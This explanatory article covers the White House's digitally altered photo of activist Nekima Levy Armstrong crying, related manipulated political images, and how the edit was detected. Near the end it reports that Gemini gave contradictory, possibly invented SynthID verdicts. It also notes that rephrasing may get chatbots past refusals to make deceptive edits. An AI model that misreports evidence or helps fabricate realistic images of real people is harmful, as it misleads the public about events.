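# The White House's altered arrest photo and its reply that "the memes will continue"

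## What the White House posted and how it answered critics

On 22 January 2026, the official White House account on X (formerly Twitter) posted an arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and activist from Minneapolis, that had been altered to show her sobbing as a federal agent led her away. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had posted the same picture about half an hour earlier, and in that version Levy Armstrong's face is calm. Reporters and X users soon noticed the difference. A White House communications official replied that "the memes will continue". Misinformation researchers objected that calling the manipulated photograph a meme made it sound like a joke.

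### The protest at Cities Church

Levy Armstrong was well known in Minnesota long before the arrest. She moved there in 2003 and was the founding director of a civil rights legal clinic at the University of St. Thomas School of Law. She has also been president of the local branch of the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, and an adviser to Black Lives Matter, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026). At the time of the protest she led the Racial Justice Network, a local grassroots group.

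On 7 January an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, shot dead Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in Minneapolis. Federal immigration operations in the area had grown sharply, and protests spread across Minneapolis and neighbouring St. Paul. On Sunday 18 January activists entered a service at Cities Church, a Southern Baptist congregation in St. Paul, and chanted "ICE out" and "Justice for Renee Good", as GBH (2026) reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that there were about three dozen activists and that some walked up to the pulpit.

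They chose that church because they said one of its pastors, David Easterwood, also ran the local ICE field office. Brook (2026), in *The curious case of the ICE pastor*, reported for the Associated Press that the church's website lists Easterwood as a pastor, and that his personal details appear to match those of the man whom court filings identify as acting director of the St. Paul office. In a 5 January filing, Easterwood had defended the agents' tactics in Minnesota, including swapping licence plates and spraying protesters with chemical irritants, and had written that agents faced growing threats. He did not lead the part of the service shown in the protesters' livestream, and it is unclear whether he was in the building.

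Levy Armstrong, an ordained reverend, called it "almost unfathomable" that someone overseeing those agents could serve as a pastor. She told the Associated Press that people more troubled by an interrupted Sunday service than by ICE's actions in the community needed to check their theology.

The church's leaders saw the morning very differently, writing in a statement that "agitators jarringly disrupted our worship gathering" (*St. Paul church considers legal action against anti-ICE activists who disrupted service*, The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2026). The government went further in the affidavit behind the criminal complaint, which is quoted in Gottfried's *3 arrested after St. Paul church protest released from jail* (2026). It alleges that 30 to 40 people acting together terrorised parishioners, including young children, and that one woman fell and hurt herself as worshippers left by a side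 door. The activists maintain that they protested peacefully. These accounts explain the phrase "church riots", which officials used in their posts four days later, but they don't settle whether anyone committed a crime.

### Two photographs, thirty-three minutes apart

The Justice Department opened a civil rights investigation on the day of the protest. On Thursday 22 January, agents from the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations arrested Levy Armstrong; Chauntyll Allen, a member of the St. Paul school board; and William Kelly, a social media personality. Levy Armstrong and Allen faced a charge of conspiring to violate other people's right to worship.

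Officials publicised the arrest at once. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced on X at 9:28 a.m. US Eastern time that agents had Levy Armstrong in custody. Noem posted the original photo of the arrest at 10:21, and the White House posted the altered photo at 10:54. These times come from *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

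In text that TheWrap reproduced, Noem credited the arresting agents, named the federal statute and accused Levy Armstrong of playing "a key role" in organising the "Church Riots". In the photograph, Levy Armstrong walks with her hands behind her back and a neutral expression. An agent with a blurred face and a badge hanging from the neck is behind her.

In the White House version, her mouth is open, her forehead is wrinkled and tears run down her cheeks, according to the news agency AFP in Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). The New York Times' *White House Posts Photo Altered to Show Arrested Minnesota Protester Crying* (2026) reported that her skin also appears darker. Most of the other coverage mentioned only her expression, and none of the official replies addressed skin colour, so nobody outside the White House can say whether someone darkened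 it on purpose or whether it was a side effect of the edit.

Across the picture ran a caption in capitals. It announced the arrest of a "far-left agitator" for "orchestrating church riots in Minnesota".

The rest of the scene matches. The Associated Press pointed out that the badge hangs in the same position in both versions and that both show light coming through a curtain to the left of Levy Armstrong's head. An agent had filmed the arrest, and both pictures appear to be stills from that footage, according to Mediaite's *Woman In AI-Altered Image Posted By White House*. If the badge, the agent and the light are all in the same place, the pictures are the same frame with a different face. Had Noem's staff picked a frame in which Levy Armstrong looked composed, and the White House one from a few seconds later, when she had broken down, more than her face would have changed, because she and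 the agent were walking. Forensic specialists who examined the pictures also concluded that someone had manipulated the White House version.

The White House did not disclose that the photo had been altered. The picture was highly realistic and had no visible mark of editing, so viewers could detect the change only by comparing it with the original, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. X users later attached a "readers added context" note that began "Digitally altered", but many people had already seen the post by then. The altered photo had drawn roughly 2.5 million views by Thursday afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

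Senior officials shared both versions. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reported that Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered photo. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt shared Noem's post, which showed the protester looking calm, while the White House's own account was circulating the version that showed the protester weeping. The reporting does not indicate that anyone coordinated the posts or that Vance knew about the edit when he reposted the photo.

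### The arrest on video

Levy Armstrong's lawyer and husband disputed the picture within hours. The lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was at the arrest, described her as "completely calm and composed and rational". Her husband, Marques Armstrong, told supporters at the St. Paul courthouse that afternoon that she had stood tall and had not cried, and that the family had video to prove it.

They released the video on Friday 23 January. According to Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, Marques Armstrong shot the video, which runs for more than seven minutes. Several federal agents approach, and Levy Armstrong asks them to treat her "with dignity and respect". One agent replies that they have to put her in handcuffs, while another holds up a phone and appears to record.

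She asks the second agent why he is recording and asks him not to. He says the recording is "not going to be on Twitter" or "anything like that" and adds, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

The agents then handcuff her and lead her to a government vehicle. On the way, she tells them that the arrest is an abuse of power and that they are punishing her for refusing to stay silent about ICE. The agent with the phone says he is not there for a political debate. She does not appear to cry at any point. Her husband's recording follows her from when the agents approach until she reaches the vehicle, so it is very unlikely that she cried off camera during the arrest.

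The evidence doesn't quite show that the agent's assurance was a lie. Levy Armstrong said on CNN on Friday evening, a few hours after leaving jail, that the man was from the FBI, had a smirk on his face, and told her he had simply been "asked to record this video". If that is right, he may have had no say in what happened to the footage and no idea what others planned for it. The assurance was still worthless. If the pictures did come from his phone, Noem had already broken it by posting the original photo before the White House posted the version altered to show Levy Armstrong crying.

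Levy Armstrong learned of the posts from her husband while she was in custody. On Thursday Magistrate Judge Douglas Micko was ready to release her and Allen on conditions, but prosecutors argued that the two might flee, and he paused the release while a higher judge reviewed it. Both women spent the night in the Sherburne County jail. On Friday District Judge Laura Provinzino called the evidence that they would flee "simply speculative" and ordered their release. They left jail early that afternoon, and Kelly was released a few hours later. The prosecution continued and later expanded to include Don Lemon, a former CNN anchor who had livestreamed the protest and has since asked for a dismissal, according to CBS News' *Don Lemon seeks dismissal of criminal civil rights charges, claiming vindictive prosecution*.

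### The official replies

Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director who has coordinated the White House's digital strategy, wrote the reply that became famous. On Thursday afternoon he reshared the altered photo on X with a short message that began "YET AGAIN" and addressed people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes". He told them that enforcement of the law would go on and that "The memes will continue." He closed by thanking readers for their attention.

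Dorr did not mention the tears, the original photo or the question people were asking. He described someone agents had arrested that morning as a perpetrator, although no court had convicted that person of anything.

When CBS News later asked whether the photo was altered, the White House press office replied with a link to his post. AFP, The New York Times and the Star Tribune got the same link. The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported in *White House Doctored Photo With AI* that it received the link too. The Associated Press asked the White House and the Department of Homeland Security for further comment and got no immediate answer from either.

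Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary, mocked the critics by imitating them in jumbled capitals, an online convention for mimicking a whiny voice. She wrote "uM, eXCuSe mE??? iS tHAt DiGiTAlLy AlTeReD", followed by a long string of question marks and exclamation marks. In the post, she neither confirmed nor denied that the photo was altered, but implied that only a tiresome person would ask.

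A White House spokesperson gave NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, more of an argument, writing in an email that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message". NOTUS had also asked about photographs of ICE detainees that President Trump had shown to reporters that Monday, and the spokesperson said those were "not digitally altered". So the White House wanted the public to accept some of its pictures of arrested people as factual, but it offered no way to tell which ones other than writing to ask.

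Several news organisations wrote that the White House had "confirmed" or "admitted" the alteration, some on thinner evidence than others. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale reported a confirmation, but the reply he quoted, which Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester* reproduces, was again the link to Dorr's post. AFP wrote more carefully that Dorr had "tacitly acknowledged" the edit. That seems right, because calling a picture a meme when the question is whether it is genuine concedes that it isn't. The explicit confirmation came from an unnamed senior White House official, who told NBC News that the image had been modified and described it as a meme. Tech Newsday's *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme* (2026) relays that exchange. Given that confirmation, and with nobody in the administration on record defending the tears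 as real, there is no serious doubt that the White House knew it had posted a changed picture and said so.

### What nobody disclosed

The White House admitted the alteration but did not explain who had made it, how or why, as IBTimes UK's *White House Confirms Altered Arrest Image 'For Giggles'* pointed out. Officials also did not say whether the editor worked from Noem's post or from the agent's footage, or who approved the result.

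The Intercept used several image search tools to look for earlier copies of the picture on the web, and the White House post appears to have been the first. This makes it less likely that a staff member picked up a supporter's joke already circulating on X. Someone outside the White House could still have made the picture and sent it in privately, since the tools find only public images.

It is unclear what tool was used to alter the photo. Levy Armstrong said from jail that the administration had used AI. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that this was likely, though he could not say how the editor had done it. AFP and the Daily Herald both wrote on the day of the post that ordinary photo-editing software was also possible. Journalists then used automated detectors, which gave partly contradictory results.

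The missing answer affects which words fit the picture. Synthetic media are images, video or sound that generative AI has made or changed, generative AI being software that produces such material on request. A deepfake is a realistic piece of synthetic media in which a real person does or says something they never did. In what it depicts, the altered photo is a textbook deepfake: a real woman weeps, convincingly, at a moment when she was composed. Strictly, though, both terms depend on how the editor worked, and an artist with a mouse and an hour to spare could in principle have painted the same tears by hand. (Here the editor probably had about half an hour, unless the White House had the footage before Noem posted.)

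Whether something is a meme, by contrast, depends on how people use it and whether they get it, not on how it was made. A meme can be a drawing, a film still with a new caption or a deepfake. In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, an Associated Press article, Huamani (2026) describes memes as carrying layered messages that amuse or inform those who understand them and mean little to outsiders. Dorr therefore answered a question about whether the picture was true by classifying it as a meme.

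## Other altered and AI-generated images from the White House and the president

Dorr had used his line about memes ten months earlier to defend an AI-generated cartoon. On 27 March 2025, the White House account on X posted the cartoon, which showed a stern immigration officer handcuffing a crying woman, according to Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025). It imitated the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. ChatGPT users had just made that style fashionable. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that the woman was Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a convicted fentanyl trafficker whom ICE had arrested in Philadelphia.

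When people objected, Dorr reshared the cartoon. In a reply reproduced by The Daily Beast, he called it "disappointing" that people were more upset about a meme than about the fentanyl crisis, accused them of defending a dealer, and ended with "The arrests will continue. The memes will continue." His January 2026 post, also in The Daily Beast, has the same structure, with "Enforcement of the law" in place of "The arrests". Its opening, "YET AGAIN", very probably refers to the March exchange. But the March reply rested on two facts that had no counterpart in January. A court had convicted Basora-Gonzalez, and by the accounts of her arrest, she really had cried.

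The phrase was already a slogan by the summer of 2025, when a White House post marking six months in office showed Trump among eagles, fireworks and a cloud of cash, with the text "The winning will continue. The deportations will continue. The memes will continue." The post appears in an NPR report, Michigan Public's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* (2025). When NPR sent questions for the story, Abigail Jackson emailed that the White House "consistently posts banger memes" and mocked the broadcaster. Dorr's X profile already had a banner in jumbled capitals imitating someone shocked at what the White House had posted, the same joke that Jackson made about the tears in January. So when reporters asked about Levy Armstrong's face in the photograph, both officials gave the answer they had already been giving about cartoons.

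### Sorting the pictures

The pictures from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how they could mislead a viewer. Open fantasies, such as Trump as Superman, look invented. Mocking composites place a real person in an invented scene, or alter that person's picture, to ridicule them. Realistic alterations change part of a genuine photograph, but the result still looks like a record of what happened. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell, made a similar distinction in an interview with Huamani for the Associated Press, calling the purpose of the altered photo "much more ambiguous" than that of the administration's earlier cartoonish images.

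| Kind | Date and account | Picture | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fantasy | 27 March 2025, White House on X | Cartoon of a weeping arrested woman | Dorr defended it as a meme |
| Mocking composite | July 2025, White House on X | A congressman's portrait with tears added | Unclear |
| Mocking composite | 5 February 2026, Trump on Truth Social | Video with the Obamas' faces on apes | Defence, then deletion and blame on a staffer |
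| Mocking composite | 5 July 2026, Trump on Truth Social | The Obamas boarding a graffiti-covered plane | No immediate reply |
| Realistic alteration | Early 2026, Trump on Truth Social | New map in a photo of a real meeting | Unclear |
| Realistic alteration | 24 September 2026, Trump on Truth Social | Changed faces and details in a photo with Xi Jinping | No comment by the next day |
| Realistic alteration | October 2026, Trump on Truth Social | "Restored" White House column | Unclear |

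Coverage of these posts mentions no label or disclosure from the accounts that shared them, so viewers had to judge each picture by how it looked. It is often unclear whether White House staff made the images or found them online, as Michigan Public noted of the 2025 posts.

### Open fantasies

Trump often shared AI-generated pictures during the 2024 campaign and continued to do so in office. In the first months of his second term, his account on Truth Social (the social network he owns) and the White House account posted pictures of him wearing a crown on the cover of *Time*, dressed as the pope, striding through the Colosseum and depicted as Superman. The White House posted the papal picture in May 2025 and drew wide criticism for religious insensitivity, according to AlterNet's *'Holding up a mirror'*.

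More images followed in 2026. One shows Trump, Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio planting an American flag in Greenland beside a sign reading "US Territory Est. 2026". Another, from 1 May, shows a shirtless Trump in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool with Vance, Rubio, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and an unidentified woman in a bikini, according to Us Weekly's *Donald Trump Shares AI-Generated Shirtless Photo With Bikini-Clad Woman*.

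A viewer may find these images tasteless, or in Greenland's case threatening, but is unlikely to think the scenes took place. The cartoon of the weeping woman, however, shows a real arrest, and a reader could learn from it that ICE had detained her and that she cried. Its drawing style still made it obvious that it was not a photograph.

Trump posted an AI-generated image of himself as a Christ-like figure, then brushed off complaints by claiming he had thought it showed him as a doctor. This account comes from *Trump Aide*, a news article reposted on a personal website, so it deserves less weight than the other accounts.

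The administration also made jokes out of real footage. In February 2025 an official account posted video of shackled immigrants boarding a plane with the caption "ASMR: Illegal Alien Deportation Flight", a reference to a genre of videos with soothing sounds. Another White House video set footage of a deportation flight to the soundtrack of a British package-holiday advertisement. Jess Glynne, whose song is in that soundtrack, wrote that the post made her sick. Ryan Milner, who studies internet culture at the College of Charleston, told NPR that making people "freak out and cry foul" was probably part of the point.

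### Mocking composites of real people

The closest precedent for the tears added to Levy Armstrong's photo involves Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. In July 2025 he criticised an immigration raid in Ventura County in which agents arrested hundreds of farmworkers. The White House account responded with his official congressional photo, altered with AI so that he seemed to be crying. Common Dreams wrote that posting fabricated pictures of the account's targets sobbing had become "a house style of sorts".

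Basora-Gonzalez, Gomez and Levy Armstrong make three people shown weeping in ten months, which supports that description, although only two of them had fabricated tears. Members of Congress don't sit for official portraits in tears, so viewers can tell the Gomez picture is a joke however well it was made. People do cry when they are arrested, so the same edit is far more believable in an arrest photo.

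The post that did the White House the most political damage came two weeks after the altered photo. On 5 February 2026, Trump's Truth Social account shared a video, just over a minute long, that promoted unfounded allegations about voting machines in the 2020 election. Near the end, the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama appear on the bodies of apes while "The Lion Sleeps Tonight" plays, according to the German broadcaster DW. White supremacists have depicted people of African descent as apes for centuries. The post was one of dozens that Trump's account made in the middle of the night, NPR reported in *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (Michigan Public, 2026).

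The official explanation changed within a day. Leavitt first defended the post, saying the clip came from "an internet meme video" that showed Trump as King of the Jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*. She asked reporters to "stop the fake outrage". Republicans then complained too. Tim Scott, a Black senator and an ally of the president, wrote that he was praying the post was fake because it was "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House", The National (2026) reported.

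On Friday, hours after Leavitt's statement, an official told reporters that a staffer had "erroneously" made the post and that it was down. A source close to Trump told NOTUS that the president had not watched the video before the staffer reposted it. That evening Trump refused to apologise, telling reporters on Air Force One, "I didn't make a mistake." When a reporter asked whether he condemned the racist part, he replied, "Of course I do."

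*Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash* (Barrow and Boak, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the same sequence, in which the White House first defended the post and then blamed a staffer. The later statements can fit together if an aide shared a video that Trump had not watched to the end and Trump meant only that the error wasn't his. Leavitt's earlier defence contradicts them, because if the post was an error bad enough to delete, people were right to object to it. The White House did not name the staffer, and its officials have said that Trump sometimes posts for himself, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

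Trump kept posting altered images about the Obamas. In June he twice shared a doctored picture of Barack Obama's new presidential library in Chicago with a huge bag of garbage on top and a wasteland around it. He wrote that in ten years the building would be "a 'Mecca' for those who hate America". On Sunday 5 July he posted a falsified photo of the couple waving from the top of aircraft stairs. The presidential plane beside them is covered in graffiti, including "Yes We Can", "BLM" and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God".

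The Associated Press described both in *Trump posts a doctored photo of the Obamas and Air Force One* (2026), published on the Canadian news site CP24. The article explained that people have used graffiti in racist messaging against Black Americans as a coded reminder of crime and urban decay. Neither the White House nor a spokeswoman for the Obamas immediately replied to the AP's request for comment.

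The library picture came with a prediction, so a reader could tell it showed an imagined future. The plane picture is easier to mistake for a real photograph, since the couple did once board such planes and wave, but graffiti on Air Force One would have been major news. In the same run of posts, Trump shared an older picture of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, gazing up at him, captioned "RESTRAINING ORDER NEEDED". The Associated Press did not call that one doctored. Someone scrolling through his account that Sunday would have seen a falsified photograph and an apparently genuine one within minutes, both posted to ridicule their subjects.

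### Realistic changes to real photographs

In August 2025 Trump met a group of European leaders, including Keir Starmer, Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and the White House released a photo of the meeting with a map of Ukraine in the room. Trump later shared a version with a map of North America in its place, marking Canada, Greenland and Venezuela as US territory, according to NE Herald's *Trump shares altered map depicting US Control Over Canada, Greenland, Venezuela*. He posted it along with the Greenland flag picture. The altered photo could mislead even viewers who know that Canada hasn't changed hands, because they could still believe that Trump showed European leaders such a map, which is false but plausible.

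In the clearest case, Trump posted an altered photograph of himself in September 2026. On 23 September he welcomed China's president, Xi Jinping, at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland, and an American B-1 bomber flew over. Trump grimaces at the bomber in the original photographs, but in the picture he posted the next day he stands upright and salutes. *Trump delte manipuleret billede* (Madsen, 2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported the change and set the posted picture beside an original by an AFP photographer.

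Other details besides his expression also differ. Trump wore gloves at the ceremony, but one is missing in the picture. The plane, parts of the background and Xi look different. So do the face and clothes of a woman standing behind Trump, whom reporters identified as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol. Melania Trump and Xi's wife, Peng Liyuan, attended the welcome but do not appear in the picture, and it is unclear whether they were erased, cropped out or covered, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*.

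The evidence that somebody altered this photograph is very strong, because anyone can compare it with press pictures and video from the same minute. The evidence that AI was used is also good. *Fälschung?* (2026), from the German broadcaster RTL, reported that experts believed AI had been used, and *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (Artuch, 2026), from the fact-checking desk of Spain's public broadcaster, reached the same conclusion. When Madsen wrote, it was still unknown who had made the edit and whether Trump knew.

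Commentators thought Crowley's new face resembled Natalie Harp, a 35-year-old aide who is often at Trump's side, and The Jerusalem Post put Harp's name in its headline. The identification is weakly supported, since it rests on a resemblance between a real woman and a small, blurry, possibly synthetic face. Crowley's replacement may have been an accident, because image generators often redraw more of a picture than the user asked for. That would also explain the lost glove and the altered plane.

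The celebrity magazine OK! also reported that the words "Only Trump" and decorative stars appeared above the leaders' heads (Abravanel, 2026, *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo*). If so, the post looked more like a poster than a news photograph, but the other outlets did not describe any lettering.

The edit made Trump look composed when he had flinched, the reverse of what the White House had done to Levy Armstrong. It's hard to see a joke in the Xi photo, and nobody in the administration is on record as calling it a meme. By the evening of 25 September, neither Trump nor the White House had commented on it.

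Three weeks later Trump posted photographs of restoration work at the White House, including a before-and-after pair of a column. Reddit users noticed that the number of steps differs between the two sides of the restored column, and that neither side matches the "before" picture. The two pictures also have a suspiciously similar camera angle. Google's detection tool flagged the restored version as "made or edited with OpenAI". These findings come from a report in the technology magazine The Verge, summarised in gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026).

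The mismatched steps and the detector's result both make some AI editing likely, but they don't show how much. Workers may have restored the column and someone may then have tidied up a real photo, or the "after" picture may be the "before" picture with AI-generated repairs. The stakes are small either way, but the only purpose of a before-and-after photo is to prove that somebody did the work.

### Fakes aimed at the president

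Opponents of the administration have also posted altered pictures. The best-documented examples come from the press office of Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. In early September 2025, the office posted an uncaptioned photo of Trump with a swollen face and neck. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2025) laid it over an Associated Press photograph from a 2022 golf tournament and found that the edges and strands of hair lined up, but the lower face and neck had changed. Other people had circulated versions of the picture since 2022.

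The picture fed rumours spreading at the time that Trump was gravely ill or already dead. MEAWW's *Is viral image of Donald Trump looking puffy and 'seriously ill' real?* reports that when fact-checkers at Snopes asked about the picture, Newsom's communications director answered, "Of course it's edited — that's why it's so funny." This is Dorr's defence with a plainer admission that the image was altered. It fails for the same reason, because without a caption, nothing told viewers it was a joke.

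On 1 October the same office posted a fake screenshot of a *People* magazine article about the White House ballroom. Lead Stories (2025) found that the screenshot kept the real headline and logo but covered the magazine's portrait with a picture of Trump dressed as Marie Antoinette. Newsom's staff present some of this as parody. A conservative user called their mock painting of Trump supporters praying over Newsom blasphemous, and they replied with a screenshot of the White House's picture of Trump as pope.

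Fabrications about immigration enforcement also spread widely after federal officers shot and killed Renee Good and, later that month, Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Huamani describes AI-generated videos of women driving away from ICE officers and of people shouting at officers or throwing food at them. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks such videos, thought most came from accounts trying to get clicks, though opponents of ICE also watched them. It would be wrong to attribute the videos to the administration's political opponents.

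In mid-September 2026, about a week before the Xi photo, two pictures spread that appeared to show Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course. Social media users identified the woman as Harp. Raw Story's *Trump White House scrambles after ‘kissing’ photo with devoted aide goes viral* (2026) describes both pictures as fabricated and reports that the White House responded on Wednesday 16 September. The entertainment site Bored Panda quoted the White House as saying this was "clearly a fake photo".

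The sharper picture was plainly AI-generated. The woman in it seems to have six fingers on one hand, and the file reportedly carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Snopes the same, but he called the blurrier picture "inconclusive". That means only that the blur had destroyed the detail he would need. No evidence has surfaced that the blurrier picture records a real event.

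In this case, the White House answered a question about authenticity directly and briefly. When asked in January about the authenticity of Levy Armstrong's tears, its press office had replied with a link to Dorr's post, and in September it did not comment on the Xi photo in the first day or so. But any office would rush to deny an invented affair, and a single denial is weak evidence of a policy. The White House may also have commented on the Xi photo later, and there is no sign that it demanded a correction from Newsom.

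The February video is a better guide to when the White House backs down, because it is the only post described here that officials reportedly took down. It was offensive, but nobody could have mistaken it for real footage. Officials removed it after Republican senators objected to the racism, and its accuracy had not come up.

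## How the alteration was identified

### Comparison with the original photo

Anyone can check the alteration by overlaying the two pictures. Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist, did this on the day of the posts and concluded that someone had manipulated the White House's version, the Daily Herald reported. The Guardian built a slider that lets readers drag one picture across the other, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Almost everything in the two pictures matches except Levy Armstrong's face.

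The White House's picture, which shows the woman weeping, is the altered one. An overlay shows only that the two pictures differ, which leaves open the possibility that Noem's staff started with the weeping picture and made her look calm. The husband's video, the lawyer's account and the White House's admission rule that out.

The method only works if the public can see an original, and here that was a matter of luck. If Noem had not posted hers, the altered photo might have been the only picture of the moment in circulation on Thursday. The only evidence against it would then have been the lawyer's and the husband's accounts, until the family released its video on Friday. The husband filmed from a different spot, so nobody could have laid the video over the photo to show exactly what the editor had changed.

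The Intercept's image search has the same limit. It traced the original photo to two posts by Noem only because she had made the picture public. A scene that generative AI produces entirely from a typed description has no original to find.

### The New York Times' tests

The overlay also can't show how the photo was edited. The New York Times first ran both pictures through a detector from Resemble.AI, which sells deepfake-detection software. The detector rated Noem's picture as real and found signs of manipulation on Levy Armstrong's face in the White House's version.

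Detectors of this kind are usually neural networks trained on many real and synthetic images to recognize statistical traces that generation or editing leaves behind, such as a patch of skin whose grain doesn't match the rest of the frame. They don't require the original image or help from the company whose tool made the picture. But they can misjudge kinds of images that were missing from their training data, and their output is often a score with no explanation.

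*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its own watermark, describes such detectors as generally less reliable and adds that even a reliable one wouldn't necessarily establish where a picture came from. DeepMind has a rival method to promote, but the point about origin is right. Here the detector gave the correct answer for two pictures whose status was already known, and it located the change in the same place as the overlay. That makes the result credible, though it adds little to what the overlay already showed.

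The journalists then asked two chatbots, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter the photo Noem had posted. Both produced images nearly identical to the White House's. The edit therefore needed no special skill, which fits the half-hour between the two posts. Because both chatbots came so close, the resemblance doesn't show which tool made the White House's version.

Particle.news' *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears* reports that the technology site Gizmodo tried more chatbots. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT would make the crying edit, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused. This second-hand summary is one sentence long and omits the wording of the requests. A chatbot that refuses once may also comply when the user rephrases the request, so the summary is thin evidence of how firmly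 each company blocks such edits. If it is accurate, the editor could have used at least three popular products.

### How a generative edit changes one part of a picture

Generative software makes a new face, whereas an artist working by hand would paint tears onto the existing one. In a common method called inpainting, the user or the program first marks a region of the photograph. The program fills that region with random noise and then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, a neural network predicts a cleaner picture from the typed instruction and the untouched pixels around the region. Because the network uses those pixels, the new face matches the light, angle and sharpness of the rest of the photograph. The program then inserts the new patch into the original photograph.

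With a chatbot, the user usually uploads a photograph and types a request without marking a region, and the model produces a completely new picture based on the old one. The model is trained to leave alone whatever the request doesn't mention, but it doesn't always do so, which may be why Trump is missing a glove in his picture with Xi. With either method, the model may also change features of the face that nobody asked it to change, including skin tone.

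A patched photograph and a fully redrawn one leave different traces, but the copies on X make it hard to tell which method the editor used. Social media platforms generally compress uploaded pictures, which slightly changes pixel values across the whole frame, so small differences between the two posts outside the face don't prove that the editor redrew the whole picture.

### How SynthID places and reads a watermark

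The company behind an image tool can add a watermark to each picture the tool produces, and a matching detector can look for the mark later. Google's version, SynthID, uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder slightly changes the pixel values of a finished picture in a way that people can't see. The decoder gives any picture a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked it. Since the marking happens after generation, the same pair works with any image model. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

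Training has to make the mark easy for the decoder to detect but hard for people to see. Gowal and colleagues require the perceptible difference d(x, f(x)) between a picture x and its marked version f(x) to stay within a small limit ε. Within that limit, training reduces how often the decoder misses marked pictures or flags clean ones. Training also includes cropped, rotated, recoloured and compressed copies, so the networks learn patterns that survive those changes. A larger ε would make the mark more durable but also easier to see.

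Engineers then choose the score above which a picture counts as watermarked, based on how many clean pictures they are willing to flag by mistake. The paper also describes a method that compares a picture's score with those of two stored collections, one of clean pictures and one of marked ones. The system reports a watermark if the score is higher than nearly all the clean ones, and no watermark if it is lower than nearly all the marked ones. If the score falls in between, the system can abstain.

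Google DeepMind tested SynthID-O, a variant it offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 0.1% of unwatermarked pictures, the decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks. It found 99.72% when each change was at its harshest setting, and 98.06% when harsh changes were combined. Overlaid text and logos made no difference. If the variant behind Gemini performs about as well, the White House's caption and X's compression should not have destroyed a SynthID watermark that covered the whole altered photo.

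The mark might not have covered the whole photo, though. An editor could have pasted only the face from an AI tool's output into the original, leaving a watermark in a small fraction of the frame. Gowal and colleagues list handling such "fractional watermarks" as future work. On its help page for checking files in Gemini, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google warns that minor alterations "might not carry a detectable watermark". It also tells users there that if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture, which is too strong a claim given its own warning.

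### The Intercept's three tests

*Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes how journalists at The Intercept followed Google's instructions on 22 January and asked Gemini to check the altered photo for a SynthID watermark. They uploaded three files: the picture saved from the White House's post, a copy they had cropped and re-encoded to see whether a watermark would survive, and Noem's version. Gemini cited SynthID and answered that Google AI had probably generated or modified "all or part of the first two images". It described Noem's version as apparently the original. The Intercept then reported that the White House had used Google's AI.

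A few hours later, Google told the journalists that it didn't think it had an official comment to add. Minutes after that, a spokesperson wrote that the company couldn't reproduce the result, asked for the exact files and then asked whether The Intercept could reproduce it.

In the second test, Gemini's response didn't mention SynthID, although the journalists had asked for it by name, and described the White House's picture as "an authentic photograph". In a third test less than an hour later, the response cited SynthID and stated that the image "was not made with Google AI", but that other companies' AI might have been involved.

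Google kept asking for the wording of the first request. The journalists had not saved it, but they described it and gave Google the files so it could look up the queries in its logs. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager at Google, said "none of us here have been able to" replicate the first result. After more questions she wrote, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." On 24 January The Intercept revised its original story and headline to reflect the conflicting answers.

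The second answer is easy to discount because Gemini may never have called the decoder, and it described a woman "looking stoic" when asked about a picture of her sobbing. The first and third answers contradict each other.

Gemini's first answer, that technical markers in the files showed the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance", can't have come entirely from a watermark. A SynthID decoder detects a mark and can read a short code hidden in it, but it has no earlier version of the picture to compare. Gemini did have one, because the journalists had uploaded Noem's photo alongside the altered one. It may have inferred the alteration from the difference between the faces and presented that guess as a SynthID result. Or the decoder may have found a real mark, and Gemini added the explanation.

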